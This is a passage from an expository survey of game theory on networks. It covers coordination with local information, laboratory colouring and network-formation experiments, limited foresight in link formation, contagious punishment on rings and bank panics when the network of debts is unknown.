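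Seeing further helps players coordinate on lines, grids and networks without hubs that can be drawn on paper without links crossing, but not on networks that branch like a tree. In a large network where everybody has three neighbours and there are no short loops, a community of n people has only n − 1 links inside it but n + 2 leading out. However people form communities, more than a third of all links run between them, so leaders leave more than a sixth of neighbouring pairs clashing. Increasing r doesn't fix this as long as r is small enough that nobody's view contains a loop.

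Other strategies can't achieve near-perfect coordination on these networks either, even if players obey every instruction. Hutchcroft and colleagues prove that if every division into communities cuts at least a share ε of the links, then at least ε²/16 of neighbouring pairs must clash. This limit is weak. If ε is 40%, leaders leave 20% of pairs clashing, while the theorem rules out only strategies that leave fewer than 1%. Still, large random networks with an average of more than one link per person aren't amenable, and neither are many of the "small-world" networks used to model social life. Local messages probably can't bring a whole real society close to agreement on an arbitrary convention.

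The line does well here because a clash between two blocks harms only the two people at the border. Among the farmers, one person's doubt about a neighbour gives the next person a reason to doubt, and so on along the road.

Combining the two models suggests that showing the farmers on the line less could help them coordinate. Suppose r = 50 and the farmers form blocks of 101. Each block's leader looks at all 101 results and announces only whether most of them are good. The other farmers see only this announcement and their own result. With p = 0.7 and a good climate, each leader has about a 99.999% chance of announcing good news. A farmer at the edge of a block who hears good news is therefore more than 99.99% confident that the climate is good and that the next block has heard good news too. Planting after good news is then an equilibrium even for farmers who need to be 99.9% confident.

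The farmers can now coordinate, with two pieces of information each instead of 101. Neighbours in the same block hear the same announcement, while neighbours in different blocks depend on two separate sets of 101 results, whose majorities are easy to predict. This removes the small difference between neighbours' views that kept them from coordinating. However, the solution relies on honest leaders.

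### What happened when experimenters widened people's view

*An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks*, by Kearns, Suri and Montfort, reports experiments from January 2006 in which 55 students tried to colour networks of 38 people. Each person controlled one node and could change its colour at any time. A group succeeded if, within five minutes, everyone had a different colour from all their neighbours. Participants had only the minimum number of colours needed, and earned $5 for each success.

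Four of the networks were based on a ring. The other two grew by "preferential attachment". Newcomers tend to link to people who already have many links, and this creates hubs. The average times count unsolved trials as 300 seconds.

| Network | Average distance between players | Trials solved | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ring | 9.8 | 5 of 6 | 144 |
| Ring with 5 extra links | 5.6 | 7 of 7 | 121 |
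| Ring with 20 extra links | 3.3 | 6 of 6 | 66 |
| Ring with two highly connected leaders | 2.3 | 7 of 7 | 41 |
| Hubs, two links per newcomer | 2.6 | 2 of 6 | 220 |
| Hubs, three links per newcomer | 2.1 | 4 of 6 | 155 |

In some trials, people saw only their own and their neighbours' colours. In others, they also saw how many links each neighbour had, and in a minority they saw the colours of the whole network.

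On the ring-based networks, groups with more information finished faster. These networks have only two correct colourings, each the reverse of the other. Groups with a local view often drifted towards one solution and then towards the other, while groups with the full view quickly settled on one.

On the networks with hubs, groups failed all four trials with the full view but solved six of the eight with a local view. If the view had made no difference, the chance that all four full-view trials would be among the six failures is about 3%. Kearns and colleagues suggest that the complicated picture may have overwhelmed people, or that watching distant players distracted them from their own neighbours. They didn't test either explanation, and four trials are too few to estimate how harmful the full view is.

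Even in the local view, a bar on each screen showed the whole group's progress. This may be why people were willing to give up a colour that suited them. On 181 occasions, someone with no conflicts deliberately created one, which a player who always chose the best colour for the moment would never do. Many participants said they did this to get the group out of a dead end.

A larger set of experiments found that a wider view helped more, though not on every network. Enemark, McCubbins and Weller (2014), in *Knowledge and networks*, put students in networks of 16, with two colours and three minutes per trial, and paid each student $1 if the group succeeded. When everyone had to differ from their neighbours, groups solved 140 of 161 trials (87%). When everyone had to choose the same colour, they solved all 166, so a wider view could improve only their speed.

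For the first task, Enemark and colleagues tested four views of the network: neighbours only, neighbours and their numbers of links, those plus neighbours' neighbours, and the whole network. Average coordination times fell as the view widened, and adding neighbours' neighbours brought the biggest improvement. But a regression that compares the narrowest and widest views, and allows for the order of the trials, shows a less consistent benefit. The full view cut the time on a simple ring by about 46 seconds, from roughly 143, while the estimates for the three better-connected networks are imprecise and point towards slower coordination.

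When everyone had to agree on one colour, seeing the whole network cut the estimated time from about 16 seconds to 6 on a sparse random network. On another network, where everybody had seven links but some people were on far more of the shortest routes between others, it cut the time from about 17 seconds to 5. It had no statistically clear effect on the remaining three networks. In this task, someone who sees the whole network can ignore its links and count the colours.

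Enemark and colleagues explain why Nash equilibrium is of little use in predicting these results. If all 16 people choose once, at the same time, there are 65,536 possible outcomes, and only two of them have everyone on the same colour. Those two are equilibria, but so are 65,502 others, because in each of them at least two people would have to switch before anyone got paid. Whether a group succeeds depends on how people search for a solution, and seeing more of the network can help or distract them as they search.

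A wider view in these experiments showed people both more of the network's links and more of the other players' choices, so it isn't clear which of the two helped. The networks were also very small. In the networks with hubs, where the average distance between players was two or three links, a radius of three takes in most of the players. These experiments therefore can't test what happens when people see far but still see only a small part of the network, as in the theories of the line and the grid.

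Brocas and Carrillo came closer to the farmers' problem by giving people uncertain information about which of two colours was correct. In each round, 60% of the group received a correct private signal and 40% a wrong one. People saw their neighbours' current choices but not their signals, and had 60 to 90 seconds in which they could change their own choice. Everyone earned 50 cents if the whole group was on the correct colour at the same moment, and nothing otherwise.

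Undergraduates succeeded in 82% of rounds in groups of 10 and 70% in groups of 15, compared with 26% and 21% for high-school students. Only undergraduates played in groups of 20. Their success rate was 45% when they saw more neighbours and the wrong signals were evenly spread, and 5% when they saw fewer neighbours and the wrong signals were clustered. Most of that gap may be due to the clustering. Across all group sizes, seeing fewer neighbours clearly reduced success only among high-school students, while clustering clearly reduced it only among undergraduates.

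A round ended as soon as everybody had the correct colour. So if a round was still running when a player's neighbours all agreed with them, the player knew that something was wrong, but not whether the mistake was theirs. In groups of 10, undergraduates all chose the wrong colour at some point and then moved away from it in 32% of rounds, compared with 18% for high-school students. The high-school students got stuck on the wrong colour in 8% of rounds, and the undergraduates in 1%. Brocas and Carrillo suggest that the high-school students, seeing their neighbours agree, tended to blame people elsewhere in the network and keep their own colour.

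## Which networks form when players see only nearby links or think only a few moves ahead?

In the games so far, the network was fixed and players chose what to do on it. But people also choose whom to link to. A link between two strangers can then change a player's payoff even if no one else changes their behaviour, for example by giving that player a shorter route to someone else. Players who consider only their neighbours' actions will miss such effects.

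The usual test of whether a network will last is pairwise stability, which Matthew Jackson and Asher Wolinsky introduced in 1996. A network g is pairwise stable if no player would gain by cutting one of their links, and no two unlinked players would agree to add one. In symbols, where u is a player's payoff:

- If i and j are linked, then uᵢ(g) ≥ uᵢ(g without the link), and the same holds for j.
- If i and j are not linked and i would gain from a link, then j would lose from it.

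This test is myopic because each player compares the current network with one that differs by a single link and ignores what others might do next. Players must also know how the change would affect them, which can require knowledge of links far away.

Jackson and Wolinsky's example of researchers choosing co-authors shows where myopic choices can lead. Morbitzer, Buskens and colleagues (2014), in *How Farsightedness Affects Network Formation*, use the same example to study foresight. A researcher with nᵢ co-authors earns, from each co-author j,

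1/nᵢ + 1/nⱼ + 1/(nᵢnⱼ)

A researcher's payoff from a joint paper is the time that each coauthor has for it, plus a bonus for working on it together. Four researchers in two pairs earn 3 each. If a researcher from one pair also starts a paper with a researcher from the other, those two earn 3.25 each and their original partners drop to 2. The original partners then start a paper together, and all four earn 2.5. The two remaining links are also worth adding, one at a time, which leads to the complete network, where everyone works with everyone and earns 2.33. This network is pairwise stable, although all four were better off in pairs.

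### Buying links in a network you can't see

In a network creation game, players buy links to get closer to everyone else. A player can buy a link to any other player for α without their consent, and everyone can use it. A player's total cost is what it pays for links plus a distance cost, which is the sum of its distances to all other players in the "sum" version and its distance to the furthest player in the "max" version.

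The price of anarchy measures how badly such a game can turn out:

price of anarchy = (total cost in the worst equilibrium) / (lowest possible total cost)

A price of anarchy of 1 means that selfish players always reach the best network, while a value of 10 means that they can end up with a network whose total cost is ten times the minimum.

Bilò and colleagues study players who see everything within k links of themselves and nothing beyond, and who don't know how many players there are. Players change their links only if the change would lower their cost in every network that fits what they see, and a network is an equilibrium if no player can make such a change.

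In the max game, unseen players could only make a new link more useful, so the worst case for a player is that nobody exists outside its view. A player who assumes the worst case therefore acts as if the network contained only the players within k links.

In a ring of 1,000 players who have each bought one link, with α = 4 and k = 5, each player sees five players on either side. One extra link wouldn't reduce the distance to the furthest player in view, because someone on the other side would still be five links away. Two extra links would reduce that distance from 5 to 2 but cost 8, so they aren't worth buying either. In the whole ring, the furthest player is 500 links away, and a single link across it would halve that distance for a price of 4. The ring costs its players 504,000 in total, about 84 times the 5,995 they would pay in a star.

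Bilò and colleagues show that when players see only nearby links and α is at least k − 1, the price of anarchy grows at least in proportion to n/(1 + α), where n is the number of players. With full information and α of at least 129, the price of anarchy stays below a constant for any n.

The ring depends on players assuming the worst case as well as seeing only nearby links. A player who sees five others in each direction, with no sign that the line is about to end, would normally guess that there are more. Given any reasonable guess about how many, the player might well buy a link. Bilò and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with probabilities as a next step.

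In the sum game, a cautious player refuses any change that lengthens its route to someone at the edge of its view, because any number of unseen players might be behind that person.

### Trying out a link before keeping it

In *Network Creation Games*, Cord-Landwehr and Lenzner (2015) also limit players to local changes. A player can cut a link, or buy or redirect one to someone within k links, but it can try each change and see how its actual costs are affected. So even if a player can't see the thousand players behind an acquaintance, it will notice that a link towards them lowers its costs.

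For the sum game with α = 100 and at least 20,000 players, the two sets of results compare as follows.

| View | Players who fear the worst | Players who can try out changes |
|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | price of anarchy grows at least in proportion to the number of players | no two players more than 104 links apart, so the price has a fixed upper limit |
| k = 6 | not settled by these results | same equilibria as with full information |
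| k = 22 or more | same equilibria as with full information | same equilibria as with full information |

The figure of 22 comes from a limit on how far apart two players can be in equilibrium. Suppose two players are k links apart and can see each other. If one buys a direct link to the other, its distance to that player falls by k − 1, its distance to the next player back along the route falls by k − 3, and so on. The total reduction is about k²/4. In equilibrium this can't be much more than α, so k can't exceed 1 + 2√α, or 21 when α is 100. If players can see further than that, they can all see each other in equilibrium.

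In the sum game, most of the harm in the cautious model comes from players not knowing what a nearby link would do for them, and much less from their being unable to link to distant players. Letting players try out nearby links still doesn't remove all of the harm. Cord-Landwehr and Lenzner give the example of a tree in which every player above the bottom row has bought links to two players below it, and α = (k − 1)n. A link within k steps shortens each route by at most k − 1, so it can never save more than it costs. With about a million players and k = 2, this tree costs roughly 12 times as much as a star. A player in the bottom row who could link straight to the top would save about 16 times the price of the link.

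In the max game, trying out changes can fail to help players. On a ring with an odd number of players, everyone has two furthest players, one in each direction. At k = 2, a single new link brings only one of them closer, so the player sees no improvement and drops the link. The price of anarchy then grows in proportion to n, much as it does for the cautious players.

A network operator could try out a link by adding it for a day and measuring the delays, but a merger or a friendship is harder to try out. There may also be too many combinations of changes to test, although players don't need to test them all. Cord-Landwehr and Lenzner prove that if no single local change helps a player, no combination of local changes can cut its cost to less than a third of its current level.

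Results about the worst equilibrium don't show how often players reach it. Bilò and colleagues simulated about 36,000 runs of the max game, starting from random trees and random graphs with 20 to 200 players. Players took turns making their best change given what they could see. Only five runs cycled without settling, and in nearly all settings more than 95% of runs settled within seven rounds.

For trees of 100 players and k = 7, the average player ended up seeing more than 99 of the 100 players. Players who can see far enough buy links that shorten distances in the network, which brings more of it into view. At α = 10, the final networks cost much less once k was above 6. With smaller views, their cost relative to the best network rose in proportion to the number of players, as the theory predicts. One advantage of narrow views was that players' costs were more equal. With wider views and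 low link costs, some players became hubs with more than 80 links, although no player bought more than nine.

A radius of 7 covers nearly all of each of these small networks, so we can infer little from the simulations about a network of millions. The simulations do suggest that a moderately wide view can be enough if players start from a random network rather than one built to trap them, such as the ring.

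### When ignorance keeps a good network in place

McBride (2006), in *Limited Observation in Mutual Consent Networks*, extends pairwise stability to players who see only some of the others' links and are unsure how much a link is worth. Limited observation generally adds inefficient stable networks, but McBride finds that it can also add efficient ones.

The example of the four co-authors shows how this could happen. Suppose that each researcher knows only their own partner's links and wrongly believes that the members of the other pair have three co-authors each. A researcher would then expect to earn 2.88 instead of 3 by joining one of them, and so wouldn't suggest a joint paper. Nobody sees anything to contradict this belief, as in a self-confirming equilibrium, so the four stay in the two pairs that are best for them as a group. With full information, they would have formed links between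 the pairs and all earned less.

In *Position-specific Information in Social Networks* (2006), McBride distinguishes between not knowing other people's links and not knowing the value of new ones. Each leads to a different kind of inefficient equilibrium, and the inefficiencies grow in number and scope as information becomes more local.

People may also misjudge how important they are. *Bridging Network Gaps Under Limited Perception* (Cabau and Tenev, 2026) studies players who want to be indispensable go-betweens. You are essential to a pair of players if they would have no route to each other without you. Your payoff is your share of all essential roles in the part of the network within x links of you.

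On a line of five players, seeing more of the line reveals competitors and lowers the payoffs of the three middle players. At x = 1, each of them sees only two neighbours who aren't linked to each other, and gets the full payoff of 1. At x = 2, player 2 also sees player 4, but only as the end of a line, and gets 0.5. With the whole line in view, player 3 is essential to four pairs and gets 0.4, while players 2 and 4 are essential to three pairs each and get 0.3.

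A wider view doesn't simply make fewer networks stable. Take a ring of twelve players:

- At x = 1, everyone believes they are the only connection between their two neighbours. They are all content, and the ring is stable.
- At x = 2, everyone sees a line of five with rivals on it. Some players would gain by adding links to bypass them, so the ring isn't stable.
- With the whole ring in view, everyone knows that there is always another way round and that nobody is essential. Nobody could become essential by cutting one of their own links or adding a new one, so the ring is stable again.

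Of the three, therefore, only players with an intermediate view would change anything. Cabau and Tenev also find that a star is stable at every radius. With unlimited sight, every stable network is either empty or connected, and at most one player in it has a positive payoff.

In this model, though, a player's payoff itself depends on what the player can see. The model fits people who enjoy feeling indispensable better than a broker who earns commissions, because a broker on the ring would lose customers to the other route even if the broker couldn't see it.

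### A first link that loses money

Even players who see every link may fail to form a good network if they don't look ahead. Suppose three firms can connect their computer systems, but connecting is worthwhile only if all three can exchange data.

| Network | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| No links | 0 each |
| One link | −1 for each linked firm, 0 for the third |
| Two links | 1 each |
| Three links | 3 each |

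When no links exist, any two firms that connect lose 1 each, so myopic firms never form the first link and the empty network is pairwise stable. The complete network is also pairwise stable, because cutting a link would reduce a firm's payoff from 3 to 1.

Now suppose two of the firms look two moves ahead. They see that once they are linked, the third firm will want to link to one of them, because its payoff will rise from 0 to 1 and its new partner's from −1 to 1. The pair therefore expects to earn 1 each and forms the first link. After the second link, the two firms still unconnected gain 2 each by linking, and all three earn 3. Looking two moves ahead is enough for the firms to reach a network three moves away, and the third firm doesn't need any foresight.

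Both members of the first pair need foresight, since a myopic partner would refuse the link or cut it at the first opportunity. They must also care mainly about their payoffs in the final network, because if the third firm took years to join, the losses on the way could outweigh the gain. If the two-link network also gave the firms −1 each, looking two moves ahead would no longer be enough, and the pair would have to look ahead to the third link.

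In large networks, a small change in payoffs may cause myopic players to switch between having few links and many. Betancourt (2025), in *The Strength of Local Structures in Decentralized Network Formation*, studies players who meet at random and consider one link at a time, with some randomness in their choices. In one example, firms pay to offer a trading link and gain only if the other firm makes the same offer. As a tax gradually reduces the gains from trade, the network can suddenly go from dense to sparse.

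### How far ahead is far enough?

Economists use farsighted improving paths to define foresight in general. Each path is a series of networks, each differing from the last by one link. Whoever adds or cuts a link must prefer the network at the end of the path to the current one, even if the next network is worse for them. When two players add a link, at least one must strictly prefer the final network, and the other must like it at least as much as the current one. The path from no links to three links in the firms' example qualifies because every firm that adds a link is earning less than 3 at the time.

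The simplest definition of farsighted stability requires that no such path leads away from a network. Sometimes no network passes this test, so theorists usually look for a stable set of networks instead. Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2009) propose one such definition in *Farsightedly stable networks* and show that a stable set always exists. If one network is better for everybody than all the others, they predict only that network. For the three firms, this is the complete network.

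The definition puts no limit on how long a path can be. In *Stability of networks under horizon-K farsightedness*, the same three economists, Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, limit players to looking K moves ahead. A set of networks is a horizon-K farsighted set if it meets three conditions:

- Players are deterred from moving to a network outside the set, because within their horizon they might end up no better off.
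- From every network outside the set, players can reach the set through a series of farsighted improving paths, each at most K moves long.
- No smaller set within it meets the first two conditions.

For the three firms, the set for K = 1 contains only the empty network and the complete network, because myopic firms can't leave either. With K = 2, the firms can go from no links to two links in one path and add the third link in another. The complete network must still be in the set, since no firm can gain by leaving it, but it now meets the conditions on its own, so the empty network is no longer in the set.

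An earlier version of the same work, *Stability of networks under level-K farsightedness* (2014), shows that such a set always exists. For K = 1, there is exactly one such set, and it contains every group of networks that myopic players can move within but never leave.

How large K has to be depends on the game. In *Horizon-K Farsightedness in Criminal Networks*, Herings and colleagues find that for n criminals, looking n − 1 moves ahead is enough to make the complete network the only prediction. For a gang of ten, nine moves are enough, although the complete network has 45 links. Looking nine moves ahead requires far less than unlimited foresight, but much more than most people can probably manage.

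A little foresight can also leave the myopic prediction unchanged. In *Limited Farsightedness in R&D Network Formation*, Mauleon, Sempere-Monerris and Vannetelbosch (2021) study firms that form research alliances. Myopic firms can settle into two groups of nearly equal size. With unlimited foresight, the larger group has three-quarters of the firms. Mauleon and colleagues find that the two nearly equal groups remain a valid prediction for every horizon of two moves or more, while the unequal groups don't meet the conditions for limited foresight. Limited foresight therefore doesn't always give a prediction between the myopic and fully farsighted ones.

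### Co-authors who think two or three moves ahead

Foresight can also stop people from adding links. Suppose the four co-authors are still in two pairs, and two of them, one from each pair, are considering a joint paper. If they look two moves ahead, they consider what myopic colleagues would do next. The three possible moves would leave a given member of the new partnership with a payoff of 2.25, 2.5 or 3.67. If they treat these as equally likely, the average is 2.81, less than the 3 that each gets now, so they stay in their pairs.

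Morbitzer and colleagues try out three attitudes to uncertainty about a move's result, in which players judge the move by its worst, average or best possible result. Someone who considers only the best case would start the joint paper in the hope of earning 3.67. Each player also believes that everyone else looks ahead one move fewer.

Morbitzer and colleagues ran five simulations from each possible network shape with three to eight players. This table gives the share of runs that ended in the inefficient complete network when players judged moves by the average.

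| Players | Myopic | Two moves ahead | Three moves ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 51% | 16% |
| 5 | 100% | 89% | 27% |
| 6 | 99% | 93% | 32% |
| 7 | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| 8 | 99% | 98% | 97% |

Looking two moves ahead makes a big difference with four players but very little difference with six or more. Looking three moves ahead helps with up to six players, but with seven or eight it is hardly better than myopia.

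Players can also avoid the complete network without reaching the efficient one. With six players looking three moves ahead, the most common result was a network only three links short of complete. The efficient network of three separate pairs survived only in runs that started there. Foresight discouraged players from adding links but seldom led them to cut existing ones.

Players' attitudes to uncertainty mattered at least as much as how far they looked ahead. With eight players looking three moves ahead, 981 networks were stable if players assumed the worst outcome, seven if they used the average, and only one, the complete network, if they assumed the best. The further cautious players look, the more ways they find for a change to go wrong, so they leave almost everything as it is. Optimists can nearly always find a path to a better position, so they keep changing links until there are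 none left to add.

### Four people building a network in the laboratory

Experiments by Georg Kirchsteiger and others in 2016, and by Mariya Teteryatnikova and James Tremewan in 2020, tested myopic predictions against farsighted ones. Dekel (2023), in *Essays on Network Formation and Farsighted Behavior*, built on Kirchsteiger's design and distinguished two kinds of foresight.

In Dekel's experiment, 120 people in Paris played in groups of four, with four rounds per group. Each round began with no links. At every stage, the computer picked one person, who could add or cut one of their own links without the other person's consent. (In Kirchsteiger's game, both had to agree to a new link.) The round ended if all four then voted to stop. From stage 26 on, it also had a 20% chance of ending at each stage. Only the final network counted for payment.

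These were the payoffs in the most important networks:

| Network | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| No links | 10 each |
| Two separate pairs | 20 each |
| Ring | 30 each |
| All links but one | 50 for the two who aren't linked to each other, 25 for the other two |
| Complete | 40 each |

Myopic players should form two pairs and stop, because a link between the pairs lowers everyone's payoff to 5 or 0. Players who look two moves ahead can add that link despite the loss, because one more link then completes the ring and gives everyone a payoff of 30.

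Getting from the ring to the complete network is harder. With one link missing, only the two players who earn 50 can add it, and each would drop to 40. Most theories of foresight assume that players compare the final network with the current one, as if the current network would last if they did nothing. Under that assumption, a player earning 50 would never add the last link. The other two players, who earn 25, can cut the link between them to restore the ring and earn 30 each, so these theories predict the ring.

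Some newer theories, including Dekel's own, assume that players also foresee what others will do if they themselves do nothing. A player with 50 who expects the other two to cut their link has a reason to act first and accept 40. These theories predict the complete network or the network missing one link.

Of the 120 rounds, 114 ended by a unanimous vote. Of those, 101 ended at one of the two networks that the newer theories predict, nearly always the complete one, while 10 ended at the ring and two at the two pairs. The pattern was the same in each group's first round, so people didn't need to learn it by playing.

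This is strong evidence against myopia in this game, but weaker evidence that people reasoned as the newer theories assume. The complete network gives everyone the same amount and has the highest total, 160, so it was an obvious target. People had the payoff table in front of them and could try out any network on screen before they moved. Many may have simply picked the best fair outcome from the table and voted against stopping until they reached it.

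Dekel argues that a dislike of inequality doesn't explain the result. People who were earning 50 while two others earned 25 voted to stop 74% of the time. They were evidently happy with inequality in their favour, and the round continued because someone else objected. This makes a pure taste for fairness an unlikely explanation, but those who voted "no" while earning 25 could still have been aiming for the complete network without working out anyone's moves.

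A separate test suggests that many of them couldn't have calculated the whole route to the complete network, which takes at least six moves to build. Before the game, everyone answered ten questions about a race in which two players take turns adding one, two or three tokens to a basket, and whoever adds the fifteenth wins. Dekel's estimates imply that people answered about 91% of the questions correctly when they didn't have to think about the opponent's future moves, but only about 36% when they had to look three steps ahead.

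People who did better on this test made slightly fewer myopic moves in the network game. In the same position, each extra correct answer reduced the chance of a myopic move by about one percentage point. Groups whose members all had high scores reached their final network about two to seven stages sooner than groups with mixed scores. The overall average was about ten stages.

The experiment also used networks of only four people, the size at which Morbitzer and colleagues found that looking two moves ahead makes the most difference. A network that small lets everyone see every link. A group of eight would have 28 possible links and 12,346 differently shaped networks, far too many for a payoff table, and might find it much harder to agree on a target.

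## When should a player with only local knowledge still react to distant events?

Players who can see only their neighbours should still react to some distant events. A firm may have to keep its promises because the effects of breaking them would spread through the network and come back to it. A bank may have to protect itself against a failure elsewhere because it can't tell how far away the failure is. A player with short-sighted neighbours can sometimes profit by changing what those neighbours do.

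### When cheating comes back round

Suppose five firms are arranged in a ring, and in every round each firm can help the next one. Helping costs 1, and receiving help is worth 3. Each firm sees only whether the previous firm helped it. If all five help, each earns 2 per round. But in any round a firm earns more by not helping, so myopic firms would never help, and all would earn 0.

Suppose each firm helps until the firm before it fails to help and then never helps again. If firm 1 stops in round one, firm 2 stops in round two, and so on until firm 5 stops helping firm 1.

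| Round | Firms that don't help | Firm 1's payoff | Firm 1's payoff if it had kept helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 onwards | all | 0 | 2 |

Firm 1 gains 1 in each of the first four rounds and loses 2 in every round after that. Whether this deters it depends on its patience. Say that a firm values each round at a fraction w of the round before. On a ring of n firms, a cheat saves 1 per round from the start and loses help worth 3 per round from round n, so the threat deters cheating if

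wⁿ⁻¹ ≥ 1/3

For the threat to work, w must be at least 0.76 on a ring of five firms, 0.89 on a ring of ten and 0.99 on a ring of 100. If w is 0.9, the threat works on rings of up to 11 firms.

Firms 2 to 5 need no foresight to carry out the punishment. Once firm 2 has lost firm 1's help for good, helping firm 3 would only cost it money. Firm 1, however, would have to add up its payoffs over at least six rounds to see that cheating is unprofitable, even if it valued all rounds equally. On a ring of 100 firms, it would have to add up 149 rounds. If firms look only a few rounds ahead, one of them will cheat and they will all end up with nothing.

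Firm 1 doesn't need to know the exact length of the ring. Suppose w is 0.9 and firm 1 thinks the ring is equally likely to have five firms or 20. The average of 0.9⁴ and 0.9¹⁹ is about 0.40, which is more than 1/3, so firm 1 doesn't cheat. It would cheat if it knew there were 20 firms, but the possibility that there are only five deters it.

Economists first studied this kind of punishment among strangers rather than on fixed networks. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, gives an example of a community that sustains cooperation even though each member knows only their own experience. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, studies a large population whose members meet at random, can't recognise each other, and play a game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if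 both cooperate than if both defect. Players who meet a defector defect against everyone from then on, so, as Deb and González-Díaz (2019) explain, each defection helps to spread the news that someone has defected.

Random meetings spread this news much faster than a ring does. The number of defectors roughly doubles in each round at first, so in a population of 1,000, more than half would be defecting after ten rounds. On the one-way ring, only ten firms would have stopped helping by then.

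### Victims who would rather not punish

A firm loses more by punishing when neighbours help each other. Suppose the ring is very long, and in each round every firm helps either both of its neighbours or neither. Help still costs 1 per neighbour and is worth 3 to receive, so each firm earns 4 if everyone helps. A firm that cheats would earn 6 in the first round and nothing afterwards. The threat therefore deters any firm with a w of at least 1/3, however long the ring is.

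But a patient firm 2 will not carry out the threat. If it stops helping after firm 1 cheats, it gets 3 from firm 3 in the next round and nothing after that, because firm 3 stops too. If it keeps helping, it pays 2 and receives 3 in every round. When w is above 2/3, a steady 1 per round is worth more than 3 once, so firm 2 keeps helping and firm 1 can cheat without being punished. The threat works only if w is between 1/3 and 2/3.

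A public lottery can solve this problem. Suppose that after each round there is a one-in-three chance that everyone sees a signal to forget the past and start helping again. Firm 2's current action then affects its payoff only until the next signal. If its w is 0.9, it decides whether to punish as if w were 0.6, and the threat works again. Ellison's model uses public random signals, though the 1994 paper also discusses versions without them. In the model with signals, cooperation doesn't require excessive patience and survives small amounts of noise with little loss of efficiency.

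A signal that everyone sees isn't local information, but *Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game with local interaction and local communication* (2014) shows that conversations between neighbours can be enough to restore cooperation after any history. Talking resolves any disagreement between neighbours about what each of them will do next, and nobody has to process information about the whole network.

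*Efficiency in repeated games with local interaction and uncertain local monitoring* (Nava and Piccione, 2014) studies players who each have a fixed set of opponents and see only those opponents' actions. Each player knows its own opponents but is unsure about the rest of the network. The paper proves that players can still sustain the efficient outcome if they give every possible network some probability. The strategies don't depend on what those probabilities are, so players don't need the shared prior that made the effort games with uncertain networks so demanding.

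Nava and Piccione get stronger results for networks without loops. On a ring, a defection that firm 2 passes on can travel round and reach firm 2 again from the other side, which makes it harder to tell who is punishing whom. This can't happen on a line or a tree. *Efficiency in Repeated Two-Action Games with Local Monitoring* (2011), an earlier version of the work, gives this stronger result specifically for impatient players.

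All these results show that cooperation is possible, not that it will happen, since everyone defecting forever is also an equilibrium. Contagious punishment also hurts many people who did nothing wrong. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, point out that small groups can do better because members who see each other's behaviour accurately can exclude or punish the individual responsible.

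Players who defect whatever happens are a more serious problem than occasional mistakes. On the one-way ring, a single firm that never helps stops everyone else from helping. Resetting the game doesn't fix this, because that firm immediately starts the collapse again. In the models with random meetings, a small fraction of people with fixed habits can also destroy the contagious equilibria. Large real communities surely contain a few such people, so contagion alone seems unlikely to keep many such communities honest.

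### A failure that could be anywhere

A bank may know its borrowers but not whom they have lent to. *Fire Sales in a Model of Complexity* (Caballero and Simsek, 2013) shows how this can cause a panic.

In one example, 20 banks form a ring. Each has lent 2 to the bank on one side, its debtor, and owes 2 to the bank on the other side, its creditor. Each also has 0.4 in cash and older assets worth 0.6. Assets return 1.2 per unit if a bank holds them to the end, but it can't turn them into cash on the day its debts fall due. Each bank must decide in advance whether to sell its assets and hold only cash, or keep them and buy more.

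One bank then unexpectedly has to pay an outsider 2.2 before it pays its other debts. Suppose first that everyone knows the whole ring.

1. The troubled bank sells its assets for 0.6, which brings its own funds to 1. It collects 2 from its debtor and pays out 2.2, which leaves 0.8 for its creditor, so it fails.
2. The creditor adds its own 1 to the 0.8 and can pay only 1.8 of the 2 it owes, so it fails too.
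3. The next bank receives 1.8, adds 0.2 of its own money and pays in full.

The other 17 banks lose nothing. They know this, so they are willing to buy the assets that the first three sell, and the price stays at 1.

Suppose each bank knows only its own debtor, and everyone hears which bank is in trouble. That bank's creditor knows it is exposed, but the other 18 banks can't tell which of them comes next in the chain. Caballero and Simsek assume that banks prepare for the worst arrangement they consider possible, so each of the 18 acts as if it were next.

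All 20 banks therefore want to sell, and the only buyers are outsiders who will pay, say, 0.5. Selling all its assets reduces a bank's own money from 1 to 0.7, so the losses travel further along the ring and three banks fail instead of two. Sixteen banks sell at half price to protect themselves from losses that never reach them.

So not knowing the network makes the reaction to a distant event larger. If the banks had a full map, only three would sell. The distant banks sell because they know that a bank is failing but not how near it is. They would have carried on as usual if the news had never reached them.

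The reaction also jumps as the loss gets bigger. If the troubled bank has to pay no more than 1.4, its creditor can absorb the remaining loss even at the low asset price, so banks further along are safe. Above 2, every bank sells. Between 1.4 and 2, either outcome is possible. If banks expect a price of 1, the losses stop early and it is safe to buy. If they expect 0.5, the losses spread further, the banks sell, and the price falls to 0.5.

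According to Caballero and Simsek's formula, if each bank knew the next two banks down the chain instead of one, a payment of 2.2 might or might not cause a panic. If each knew the next three, there would be no panic. The banks can't easily fill this gap in their knowledge by telling each other where they are in the chain, because those close to the failure have a reason to lie.

### Does the panic depend on assuming the worst?

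Caballero and Simsek argue that enough aversion to risk or bankruptcy has the same effect on banks as assuming the worst. In this example, the aversion would have to be very strong. Suppose a distant bank thinks it is equally likely to be in any of the 18 positions, and assets still cost 1. Selling gives it 0.8 instead of nothing if it is next in line, but costs it 0.2 in lost returns if it is anywhere else. Weighted by probability, the benefit is 0.04 and the cost is 0.19, so a bank that cared only about its average payoff would keep its assets.

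It would sell only if failure did it extra harm of at least 2.6, more than twice the bank's own wealth. On a ring of 200 banks, the harm would have to be at least 38.6. As the network grows, banks that weigh the odds therefore worry less about one distant failure, while banks that prepare for the worst worry just as much. Caballero and Simsek reply that the network of debts between real banks is too complicated for anyone to sensibly put odds on. That is plausible for derivatives that banks trade privately, but the size of the panic still depends heavily on how cautious banks are when they don't know the odds.

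The model also assumes that nobody expected the shock. If banks had expected it, they would have insured themselves or held more cash. Caballero and Simsek answer that insurance against every possible failure is expensive, and that the insurers may fail in the same crisis. In 2008, the insurer AIG could not have paid without help from the Federal Reserve.

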